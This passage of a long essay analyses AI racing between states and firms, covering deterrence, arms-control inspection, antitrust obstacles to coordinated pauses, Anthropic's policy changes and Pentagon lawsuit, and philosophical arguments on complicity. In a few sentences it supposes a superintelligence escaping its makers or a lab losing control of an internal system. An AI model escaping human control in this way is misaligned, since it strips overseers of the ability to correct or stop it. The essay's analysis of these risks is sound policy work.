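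The threat may also be less mutual than its name implies. Iskander Rehman, Mueller and Michael Mazarr raised this objection in a RAND commentary in March 2025. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who might gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen, which is worth more. Similarly, a state whose AI programme is worth less than the leader's might welcome the destruction of both.

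This objection supports one part of the MAIM argument and weakens another. If the laggard has little to lose, its threat against the leader is more credible. But the leader cannot deter the laggard by threatening to respond in kind, so the laggard might attack a project that was not a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues allow for threats against assets other than AI, which could restore mutual deterrence, but they would also make a dispute about data centres more likely to grow into a general war.

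The historical evidence for their claim that states "will not sit by quietly" is mixed. They mention that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did neither, and both countries built nuclear weapons. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's enrichment programme shows that governments do sometimes act, but Iran was a much weaker opponent. A nuclear power might still attack another if it thought its survival was at stake, but the Cold War record is a reason to doubt that everyone could count on it.

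### Would anyone attack first?

A preventive attack is meant to weaken a rival before a conflict that may come later, while a pre-emptive attack is meant to stop an attack that the other side is about to launch. Mueller notes that pre-emptive war may be legal, but merely preventive war usually is not.

His chapter is written from the point of view of a country that wants to avoid such an attack. The country can protect its AI industry, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals and reward them for holding back. These policies conflict. Fortifying a data centre makes it harder to destroy but suggests that its owner wants to be free to do as it likes, while leaving it vulnerable may reassure the rival but makes it an easy target. MAIM would require the United States to accept vulnerability, and Mueller doubts that this would be simple, because the American AI industry is large, has many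 duplicate parts and is mostly privately owned.

Mueller thinks big attacks are the easiest to deter. Crippling the American industry by force would take more than a few small attacks, and a nuclear-armed victim might retaliate severely. Small attacks are harder to deter, particularly if the attacker expects nobody to trace them. They also tend to do less damage, so they may not be worth the risk of discovery.

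China may not want to attack. Mueller suggests that it could let the Americans reach AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private lab. But reaching AGI first would not necessarily end the danger, since the winner might attack its rivals to keep its lead.

Mueller advises the leader in the race not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its military power, because a frightened rival acts on what it believes. Japan went to war with the United States in 1941 partly out of strategic desperation, and he can imagine Chinese leaders feeling the same if they expected a decisive defeat in AI. The case for racing conflicts with this advice because it relies on telling the public that the winner will dominate everyone else. The American government could moderate its language, but companies that want investment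 have a strong incentive to keep making such claims.

### Does racing defeat itself?

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept two assumptions behind racing for the sake of argument. The first is that superintelligence will give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. The second is that governments are rational, well informed about this prospect, and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman conclude from these assumptions that racing risks war, loss of control and the end of liberal democracy.

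If China understood it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent, it might risk a limited attack on the American project. On this argument, there are only three ways around this. China might not have noticed what was at stake, but then the United States would have no reason to race. The Americans might hide their progress, which is unlikely with a project of this size. Or China might expect to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety. Supporters of racing often say a lead would provide that time, but by the same reasoning, a lead long enough to be useful for safety would also be long enough to provoke an attack.

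If the racers' assumptions are right, loss of control is more likely and would be worse. A system that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers if it escaped. And a state could gain such a large lead only if AI improved extremely fast, which would leave little time to work out how to control it.

Whoever commanded the system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. A government that raced to save liberal democracy from China might therefore destroy it at home, especially if it worked quickly and in secret.

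A supporter of racing would probably reject the assumption that both governments are well informed. If the Chinese government does not yet understand the stakes, the United States could build a lead with little risk of attack. Katzke and Futerman reply that there would then be no reason to race, but Chinese firms might still reach superintelligence through commercial competition without any strategic plan, or the government might recognise the stakes in two years and start a crash programme. An early lead would be useful in either case.

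But this only answers the danger of war. The other two follow from the decisive advantage itself, regardless of what China knows. To dismiss them, a supporter of racing also has to believe that people can learn to control superintelligence while racing, as Aschenbrenner does, and that constitutional checks would bind whoever had it.

The argument for holding back does not require governments to put humanity ahead of the nation. In one example, Washington believes that if it builds superintelligence, it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it, and that if it does not, China has a 20 per cent chance of building it. If Washington considers Chinese superintelligence as bad as human extinction, it will build its own. It would instead hold back if it put China's chance below 10 per cent, so an agreement that cut the chance to 5 per cent would be enough, even with some risk of cheating.

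When scientists on the Manhattan Project feared that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million. The 10 per cent risk in the example is more than 30,000 times as high. Hendrycks and colleagues would like governments to stay close to Compton's figure, but expect officials in a race to tolerate a double-digit risk if the alternative is falling behind.

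### Could rivals check an agreement?

Formal models suggest that even imperfect inspections could make restraint rational if the danger is great enough. But inspectors would still have to know what to look for, and *The Manhattan Trap* is weakest on this point.

Katzke and Futerman borrow a test from Vaynman and Volpe. A technology is easier to control if inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and if it is not so deeply embedded in the economy and the armed forces that inspections expose other secrets. AI in general fails on both counts, and Vaynman and Volpe use the test to place today's general-purpose models in a "dead zone" where arms control cannot work. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would pass, because it would need enormous and conspicuous data centres, and because nobody can depend on a system that does not exist yet.

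Who is right depends on whether a superintelligence project would look different from an ordinary commercial one. The evidence favours Vaynman and Volpe. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, powerful corporations are already financing several private "AI Manhattan Projects" that eventually aim to build superintelligence. If the same companies use the same data centres to sell a chatbot and to pursue superintelligence, inspectors cannot easily avoid seeing business secrets. Katzke and Futerman also concede that their plan would be harder to carry out if developers could train superintelligence across many sites or with much less computing power.

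Katzke and Futerman also disagree with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang about enforcement. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will break treaties that have no force behind them. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium for that reason, and because armies want the capabilities it would ban. Katzke and Futerman respond to demands for military enforcement by arguing that the prospect of war may be enough once leaders understand the danger. The two positions are fairly close in practice, since both rely on each government expecting the other to respond to a secret project, but only Katzke and Futerman would build a treaty on that expectation.

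Ferguson wants a treaty too. He recommends moving quickly to a new détente based on AI arms control, just as the superpowers moved towards arms control after the Cuban missile crisis. He also thinks less hostility between the governments would make the leading American companies behave less ruthlessly.

### A cartel for military AI

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Vaynman and Volpe propose giving up on limiting AI itself and trying to keep military AI recognisable. They suggest a cartel of the leading states and companies. Its members might put cryptographic marks on their military systems, run them on special chips or separate networks, and audit one another. Countries outside the cartel would have to follow its standards to obtain its military AI or protection.

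Missiles are a precedent for weapons becoming distinguishable from similar technology. In the 1960s, the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s, they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos to protect them from attack, and launching satellites from above ground with liquid-fuelled rockets. Anyone could then tell the two apart, though neither government had intended this.

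Governments and companies would both have self-interested reasons to join the cartel. Governments could deter rivals with weapons they could see, and would have less to fear from hidden weapons. Companies might join to charge more for certified products, get help from governments, or avoid losing customers. American chemical companies supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because being shut out of regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

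But a missile silo is hard to disguise, whereas a government could cheat by leaving the mark off a military AI system and calling it civilian. Auditors would have to search civilian systems for unmarked weapons, which brings back the inspection problem the cartel was meant to avoid. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge in a footnote that their proposal works only if the gains from cheating are small and short-lived and the first state to reach AGI cannot eliminate its adversaries. Aschenbrenner believes the opposite, and if he is right, no sensible government would rely on the cartel.

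### Preparing to come second

In the RAND paper *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, and to develop ways to counter its rivals' new AI-enabled weapons as they appear. This strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry in the Cold War. They recommend it instead of concentrating on winning or slowing AI down. They think the belief that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage is itself dangerous, because it drives an all-out race.

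This is a practical form of defensive realism. A country that expects to survive coming second has less reason to cut corners, and its resilience threatens nobody. It can also adopt the policy alone, without trusting China or inspecting anything. The policy requires giving up some efficiency, which private companies may resist.

The strategy depends on a country being able to survive coming second, which it probably can if nuclear deterrence holds and other countries can copy the leader's advances. It offers less against loss of control, since it does not try to limit the pace of AI development. Spare data centres and better defences could help a country endure a rival's new weapons, but they would not protect it from a superintelligence that escaped from one of its own labs.

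## Are AI firms bound by the same logic as states?

AI executives often explain their speed the way realists explain an arms race, by saying that whoever slows down alone will lose to somebody less careful. In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems*, Bharath Reddy of the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, finds the same collective-action problem among firms and among countries. Firms compete for users, developers and high valuations, so one that delays a model or withholds a dangerous capability may give its rivals an advantage. Governments resist slowing their firms because they are competing with other governments.

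Kenneth Waltz built structural realism by likening states to firms in a market. But the firms in his comparison had a government above them that enforced contracts and punished theft. A market can put as much pressure on firms as anarchy puts on states, though a government has the authority to change the market's rules.

### What a firm can lose

Frontier AI is so expensive that most developers have to keep raising money, and investors who expect a firm to fall behind can invest elsewhere. Staff can leave even faster, and most of them could join a rival at once, a risk governments do not face with their armies. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was chief executive again within five days.

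Staff can also push a firm towards caution. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, partly because they disagreed with the company about safety. When the Pentagon punished Anthropic in 2026 for limiting the military use of its models, OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting their employers' competitor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

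A defeated state may face conquest, but a company can go bankrupt without anyone dying. Its shareholders lose money, its staff look for other jobs, and another company buys its data centres. Hans Morgenthau's argument that leaders may not sacrifice the people in their care therefore gives a chief executive little justification for acting as a state would. A firm may reply that if it disappears, a less careful one will take its place. That could be true, but it is a claim about which firm should lead, and outsiders need evidence that this firm is more careful.

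The law does not require AI companies to maximise profit whatever the danger. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and OpenAI's business became one in October 2025. Delaware law requires directors of these companies to balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose.

The biggest difference between firms and states is that a government can bind all the firms under it at once, while no great power can bind another this way. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists some of the means governments have: fines, compulsory outside safety evaluations, and control over access to chips, electricity and data centres.

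### Why rivals may not simply agree to slow down

If two firms would each slow down provided the other did, they could agree to do so, but American law makes this risky. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, including those that fix prices or limit output. They judge others by a "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. A pact to delay better models could look a lot like a limit on output. The Justice Department can prosecute the parties, and customers can sue for three times their losses. EU law has a similar ban, which the European Commission can enforce with fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide turnover.

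Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In 1978 the National Society of Professional Engineers told the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap, dangerous designs. The Court replied that only Congress could decide that competition was bad for safety. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a Justice Department case accusing them of conspiring to hold back pollution controls. Their case shows why courts and regulators are suspicious of such agreements. If companies are allowed to agree to develop a technology slowly, they can do it to save money and claim they are being careful.

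Antitrust law is a narrower obstacle than it sounds. A firm can pause on its own, publish its safety research or copy a rival's precautions. Competitors can also lobby together for a law that would bind them all, a right the Supreme Court has protected since 1961. But they can't safely exchange promises to hold back, and in a stag hunt such promises are the easiest way to give each side confidence in the other.

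There are several possible ways round the problem:

- Firms can ask the Justice Department for a "business review letter" stating whether it intends to challenge their plan. The letter does not stop private parties from suing.
- A 1984 law on joint research, which Congress later extended to bodies that set standards, guarantees the rule of reason and limits damages to actual losses. It was written for firms that want to do research together, so it fits an agreement not to do research badly.
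- The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who take part a defence against antitrust claims. Officials used it in 2020 for pandemic supplies.
- Congress could pass an exemption for AI safety agreements, ideally with an agency to supervise them.

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and other developers should pause similar work. They considered coordinating the pause through public pressure, a contract between firms, a shared auditor or a legal requirement. The contract raises the antitrust problem directly. A shared auditor may reduce it, though courts sometimes find a conspiracy among firms that communicate only through a middleman. A legal requirement avoids it because the firms would be obeying the state rather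 than each other.

Any exemption needs someone able to tell a safety pause from a cartel. That distinction would be especially hard to draw for the military AI cartel that Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose, since they expect some companies to join it to charge more.

### Promises made alone

OpenAI made an early promise of restraint in its charter of April 2018. The company feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

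OpenAI was saying that it could accept second place, which in the formal models gives a firm less reason to cut corners. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is safety-conscious enough and close enough to AGI, and it has never publicly invoked the clause. The closest it came was in November 2023, when the board that had just dismissed Altman reportedly asked Anthropic about a merger and was turned down by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Competition authorities might also object if one leading developer stopped competing with another and began helping it.

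Anthropic made a more specific promise. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others pressed on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and more careful firms could no longer do safety research. The company concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it likely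 enough to prepare for.

An appendix sets out what remains of the pledge. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It will stop delaying once it no longer believes it has "a significant lead". If strong evidence shows that all its leading competitors can make such a case, Anthropic will match their precautions, and delay if it has to. It also promises a significant effort to adopt a competitor's better safeguard when this costs no more than it cost the competitor, but not necessarily to delay for it.

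Suppose two firms adopt this policy and are about equally advanced. Neither has clear evidence that it is well ahead, so the promise about leading does not apply. If neither has strong evidence that the other's precautions are adequate, the promise to match them does not apply either, and both firms continue development. If each could prove that its own precautions were adequate, both would have to maintain them. This is a stag hunt, and whether the firms end up cautious depends on evidence that the policy alone does not provide.

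Critics saw a retreat, as PC Gamer's headline *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* suggests. The criticism is reasonable, because Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and its pledge was valuable because it would have applied even when keeping it hurt the company. A promise that lapses when the race becomes close gives rivals little reason to relax. The company's argument also assumes that its absence would make the world more dangerous. A pause would at least remove the danger from its own models, so Anthropic has to show that losing its safety research and influence would do more harm than the pause would prevent.

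In Anthropic's favour, it changed the policy openly, and a firm that expects to break a promise under pressure should not leave others relying on it. In the July policy, Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover. Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their training in the summer of 2026, so firms can slow down alone, at least for a few weeks. GovAI adds that company policies of this kind served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, so even a promise that a firm later weakens can be useful to legislators.

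### The Pentagon and Anthropic

On the day Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, its executives met the secretary of defense, Pete Hegseth, about two other limits that they refused to give up. Judge Rita Lin sets out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were only contractual, as Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly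 see how the department used the model.

That autumn, the department demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered similar wording into the department's AI contracts, in a memorandum with a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". E. H. Carr had drawn the same contrast between utopianism and realism in 1939, but part of this disagreement was technical. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also thought existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible.

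At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no defence contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

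Hegseth relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached different results.

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| **Who counts as a risk** | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| **Ruling** | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
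| **Did the government retaliate for speech?** | Yes | No, it acted because of a contract dispute |

Lin thought the government's conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security just before he declared it a danger. Immediately afterwards, his department kept negotiating with the company and told it they were "very close". Lin also found that the government had denied Anthropic due process.

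The majority in Washington had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they held that whether the second statute applied depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The judges counted training Claude to refuse some tasks as manipulating the product. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that the government could now designate as a supply chain risk any contractor that enforced restrictions it disliked, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The article adds that a software company able to cut off a customer for non-payment might also qualify.

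The judges could disagree about what counts as a supply chain risk because the two statutes are worded differently. Their findings on retaliation are harder to reconcile because both courts were considering largely the same events. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, and on 18 November the government urged it to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

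The best argument for the Pentagon is that an army cannot depend on a supplier who may object to a lawful operation. Thayer (2026) makes this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. It is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, which Lin agreed it was free to do, but it does not explain why a contractor should have to stop using Claude for its payroll.

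### Who has power over whom?

The government could hurt Anthropic badly. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that the company has said the blacklisting cost it billions of dollars in business. The appeals court gave the harm less weight, noting that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen to more than $900 billion since its exclusion.

But the government could not easily do without Claude. Segal points out that Claude was supporting American operations in Iran even as the Pentagon designated Anthropic a risk. MeriTalk reports that by June the Pentagon had completed only about two-thirds of its move to other systems. Officials later discussed with Anthropic how to use its newer model, Mythos, in sensitive work.

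Money is part of the reason for this dependence. Segal puts federal spending on non-defence AI research at about $3.3 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, compared with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024. The companies also understand their systems better than regulators do. Segal concludes that the balance of power between American AI firms and the state is unsettled.

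Some scholars go further and describe big technology firms as nearly sovereign. Singh and Reuel cite the British East India Company, which had its own army and collected taxes, as a precedent. They also note that AI firms can deter regulation by threatening to move abroad. But Anthropic has no army, and when the executive branch tried to cut it off from much of its market, it had to ask judges for protection, an option states lack when a rival puts them under similar pressure.

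The dispute complicates the hope that government will free firms from their race, because a government that can require caution of every firm can also punish a firm for it. Anthropic lost a customer over its limits on military use, and Hegseth reminded its executives that other vendors would take the work. In this case, the pressure on Anthropic to give up a restriction came from its own government as well as from its competitors.

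The state's power over firms is clearer in China. Segal writes that the interests of Chinese technology firms and the state do not always overlap, but that the Communist Party is "in command". In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to begin. Its founder, Jack Ma, had recently criticised them in public. It is hard to imagine a Chinese AI company refusing the army's terms and then defeating it in court.

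Segal counts this stable relationship among China's competitive advantages. It could also make restraint easier. If China's leaders decided a line of research was too dangerous, they could probably stop all their firms at once, and would face fewer lawsuits and less lobbying than an American president. But if they decided to race, a Chinese firm would have far less room to refuse than an American one. Reddy reports that Chinese officials have discussed with industry whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced models, which many Chinese firms now give away.

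### Rules for every firm at once

A law can remove much of the penalty for caution because it also applies to competitors. Suppose proper testing delays a new model by two months. If only one firm tests, it may lose $1 billion in sales to its rival. If the law makes both test, neither takes customers from the other, and each bears only the cost of releasing its model later.

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The rules cover any company that offers its models in the EU, so American and Chinese competitors face the same duties there. The Commission can demand information, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of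 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A fine deters a company that cares only about money if

chance of detection × fine > gain from breaking the rule.

For a company with a turnover of $40 billion, the largest fine is $1.2 billion. If the Commission catches half of all violations, the expected fine is at most $600 million, which is less than the $1 billion that the firm in the example would gain by skipping the tests. The power to withdraw a model is therefore more important than the fine, because withdrawal can take away the sales that made cheating attractive.

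American firms face state laws but no comparable federal law, since the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, making a company's promise a legal duty. But a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause. Illinois has passed an audit law, which matters because a rule does little to reassure competitors if each firm alone judges its own compliance.

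These laws regulate only part of the race. They mostly concern disclosure and released models, but a developer could lose control of a system it uses only in its own laboratories. None of them sets a level of danger at which every firm must stop. Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. Congress could require this of every American developer but not of Chinese ones, so officials who fear losing to China may refuse.

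## Does competition excuse what would otherwise be wrong?

In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people developing advanced AI, and that it would be good if somebody other than Google got there first. They and others founded OpenAI that December. People at other AI companies have since reasoned in much the same way, as have officials who fear a rival state. Spelled out, the argument is:

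1. If we do not build advanced AI, someone else will.
2. They will build it less safely than we would, or use it worse.
3. So our building it does no harm overall, and probably does some good.
4. So we may build it, and perhaps we ought to.

People who argue that competition excuses building a dangerous AI system can agree that building it would be wrong if nobody else were going to, so they are not moral sceptics like the Athenian envoys at Melos.

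The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of reasoning in "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It" (1975). He imagines a scientist about to take a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that his country would do better not to develop them, but says, correctly, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. Glover points out that this argument would excuse almost anything, since somebody is always willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber. Few people would accept the excuse in those cases, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it, especially for consequentialists, who judge acts by their results.

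### Who is "someone else", and when would they build it?

The excuse that someone else will build advanced AI anyway leaves out when they would build it. A lab that stops when it is two years ahead of its nearest rival gives everyone up to two more years to learn how to control such systems, while a lab at the back of the field may gain the world nothing by stopping. So the excuse is weakest for the leader. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about OpenMind, a fictional company that creates digital copies of human brains and might mistreat them to keep up with its competitors. According to the paper, a front runner has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race.

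Whether a lab or a government can argue that a competitor will go ahead anyway depends on who its competitors are. If Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, an American lab's main competitors are other American labs. The lab may be correct that one of them will go ahead, but the American government can't make the same argument, because it could stop them all. It would need evidence about China's plans. Amadori and colleagues quote an Axios report that President Biden's senior officials said in private that they calculated every risk to keep China from winning. If China is not planning to build AGI quickly, *Against racing to AGI* points out, there is no urgent need to race.

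A lab can't treat its own choice as irrelevant, even if it is right to think someone else will probably build advanced AI. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) argues that a nuclear engineer may perhaps ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but not the same chance of killing a million. If a lab's withdrawal had a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe that would kill 8 billion people, withdrawing would save 800,000 lives on average. The lab's critics have to make the same calculation for the chance that its withdrawal would make a catastrophe more likely.

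### Two gunmen and one victim

Sometimes a harm would happen whatever one person did. In one of Parfit's examples, X and Y shoot the same man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes any difference to whether he dies, yet it would be absurd to conclude that neither does wrong. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Two labs that each released a system capable of causing the same disaster would be like the two gunmen.

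Parfit counts as members of the harmful group only the smallest number of people who could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. To explain why, he describes another case in which X tricks the victim into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. Y can save somebody else's life only by doing something that will kill the victim immediately and painlessly. Y does it because the victim is about to die anyway. Y would have left the victim alone if X had not used the poison, so only X acts wrongly.

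By Parfit's test, a careful lab can see itself as this second Y only if it would have stopped had its reckless rival stopped. If it would have carried on anyway, for money or prestige, it is more like one of the gunmen. If two labs would each stop on seeing the other stop, either could end the race by stopping first, so neither could say that its own choice made no difference.

In the unfinished draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit (1988) withdrew his appeal to groups because he had decided that the effects of each person's own act were enough to explain what was wrong. If the two gunmen had agreed to shoot, each did wrong in agreeing, because he made it more likely that the other would fire. If they had not agreed, and each would lose nothing by holding fire, each should hold fire if there is any chance that the other will too. If restraint by only one side would make things worse, each has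 to predict what the other will do, as in a stag hunt.

*Overdetermination and Obligation* offers another alternative to Parfit's 1984 view, suggesting that when a person's act makes no difference, their intentions determine whether it is wrong. Two labs could then build equally dangerous systems, and only the one that did so for money would have acted wrongly. Outsiders would struggle to tell which lab that was, since a lab that builds AI to prevent a disaster also needs money.

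### When every competitor has the same excuse

If every lab builds advanced AI because it expects the others to, each lab's expectation is correct, but only because they have all accepted the same argument. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* calls this kind of reasoning "perversely self-fulfilling". If every company ignored it, they would have less competition to fear.

Glover rejects "what if everyone did that?" as a reply to this excuse. He cites the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to be asked about a full description of the act. Described in full, the weapons scientist's act is taking a job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did so, the result would be the same as if they had all refused. Leaving out other people's behaviour can produce disastrous advice. A state that relies on nuclear deterrence might conclude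 that it should disarm, and be destroyed because no other state did. The fact that the excuse is self-fulfilling is therefore a good reason for labs to seek an agreement, but it does not show that one lab should stop alone.

The claim that other labs are less careful can't be true for every lab, since only one can be the most careful. But the belief can bring new labs into the race. The wish for a safer competitor helped create both OpenAI, whose founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic, whose founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

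Rendall and colleagues raise the related problem of the "unilateralist's curse". When any one of several actors can take a risky step alone, the least cautious decides for everyone. Suppose a system is too dangerous to build, and each of five labs, judging independently, has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. The chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. This supports the claim that someone will build it, but it should also worry any lab that is ready to build when the others are not, because its readiness is a sign that it may have underestimated the danger.

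### How joining a race speeds it up

Glover thinks a more promising way to answer the weapons scientist is to look at the side effects of taking the job. The scientist could do something useful instead. Refusing on principle might slightly lower the standing of weapons research among his colleagues, while taking the job would make any protest look hypocritical. Glover is especially interested in what he calls spirals, in which one person's act influences other people, whose acts then influence more, as in a run on a currency.

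AI development has had at least one such spiral. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google's managers declared a "code red" within weeks and announced a rival chatbot, Bard, in February 2023.

A lab can make the world less safe by speeding up its rivals, even if it is more careful than they are. Suppose a rival working alone would finish an advanced system in eight years, with a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe. Our lab is more careful, and its system would carry a 10 per cent risk if it finished in the same year. If we join, we have an even chance of finishing first, and only the winner's system matters. But competition leads both labs to finish after five years instead of eight, and each lost year of safety research adds 3 percentage points to the risk, whoever wins. The risk is then 29 per cent if the rival wins and 19 per cent if we do, so joining raises the overall risk from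 20 to 24 per cent.

| | We stay out | We join, and nobody hurries | We join, and both labs hurry |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Finished in** | 8 years | 8 years | 5 years |
| **Risk if the rival wins** | 20% | 20% | 29% |
| **Risk if we win** | – | 10% | 19% |
| **Overall risk** | 20% | 15% | 24% |

If we ignore the effect on the rival, joining appears to reduce the risk by 5 points. In fact it raises the risk by 4. In general, joining makes a catastrophe less likely only if

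*p* × (*r* − *o*) > *h*,

where *p* is our chance of winning, *r* and *o* are the rival's risk and our own at the original pace, and *h* is the risk that hurry adds. Here the left side is 5 points and the right side is 9. Even a 90 per cent chance of winning would only bring us level. With even odds, we would have to bring the finish forward by less than a year and eight months for our extra care to be worth it. The calculation leaves out whatever good AI might do in the years gained, which supporters of faster development would want to count.

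A lab might reply that its effect on the pace is too small to matter. Glover answers with a case in which 100 armed bandits raid a village and each steals one villager's lunch, a plate of 100 beans. A week later they return, but some now have moral doubts, so each bandit takes just one bean from every plate. No villager can notice what any one bandit took, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concludes that a person who contributes a hundredth of a harm has done a hundredth of that harm, rather than none. Similarly, if each of 52 firms brought dangerous AI forward by a week, together they would use up a year that people could have spent making it safe.

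Glover doesn't think side effects always count against taking part. They may favour taking the job if the weapons scientist has no influence, a large family to support and little hope of other work.

### George the chemist

Suppose taking part really would lead to a better result. In a well-known 1973 example from *Against Utilitarianism*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams describes George, a chemist in poor health who has small children and cannot find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no such scruples and will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

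A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would tell George to take the job. Williams doubts that this is right. He thinks utilitarians leave out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connects this idea with integrity, by which he means living by one's deepest commitments.

Williams accepts that it may sometimes be right to take part in something bad. In his companion example, a captain is about to have twenty prisoners shot, but offers to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots one. Williams allows that Jim perhaps should do it, but denies that this is obvious.

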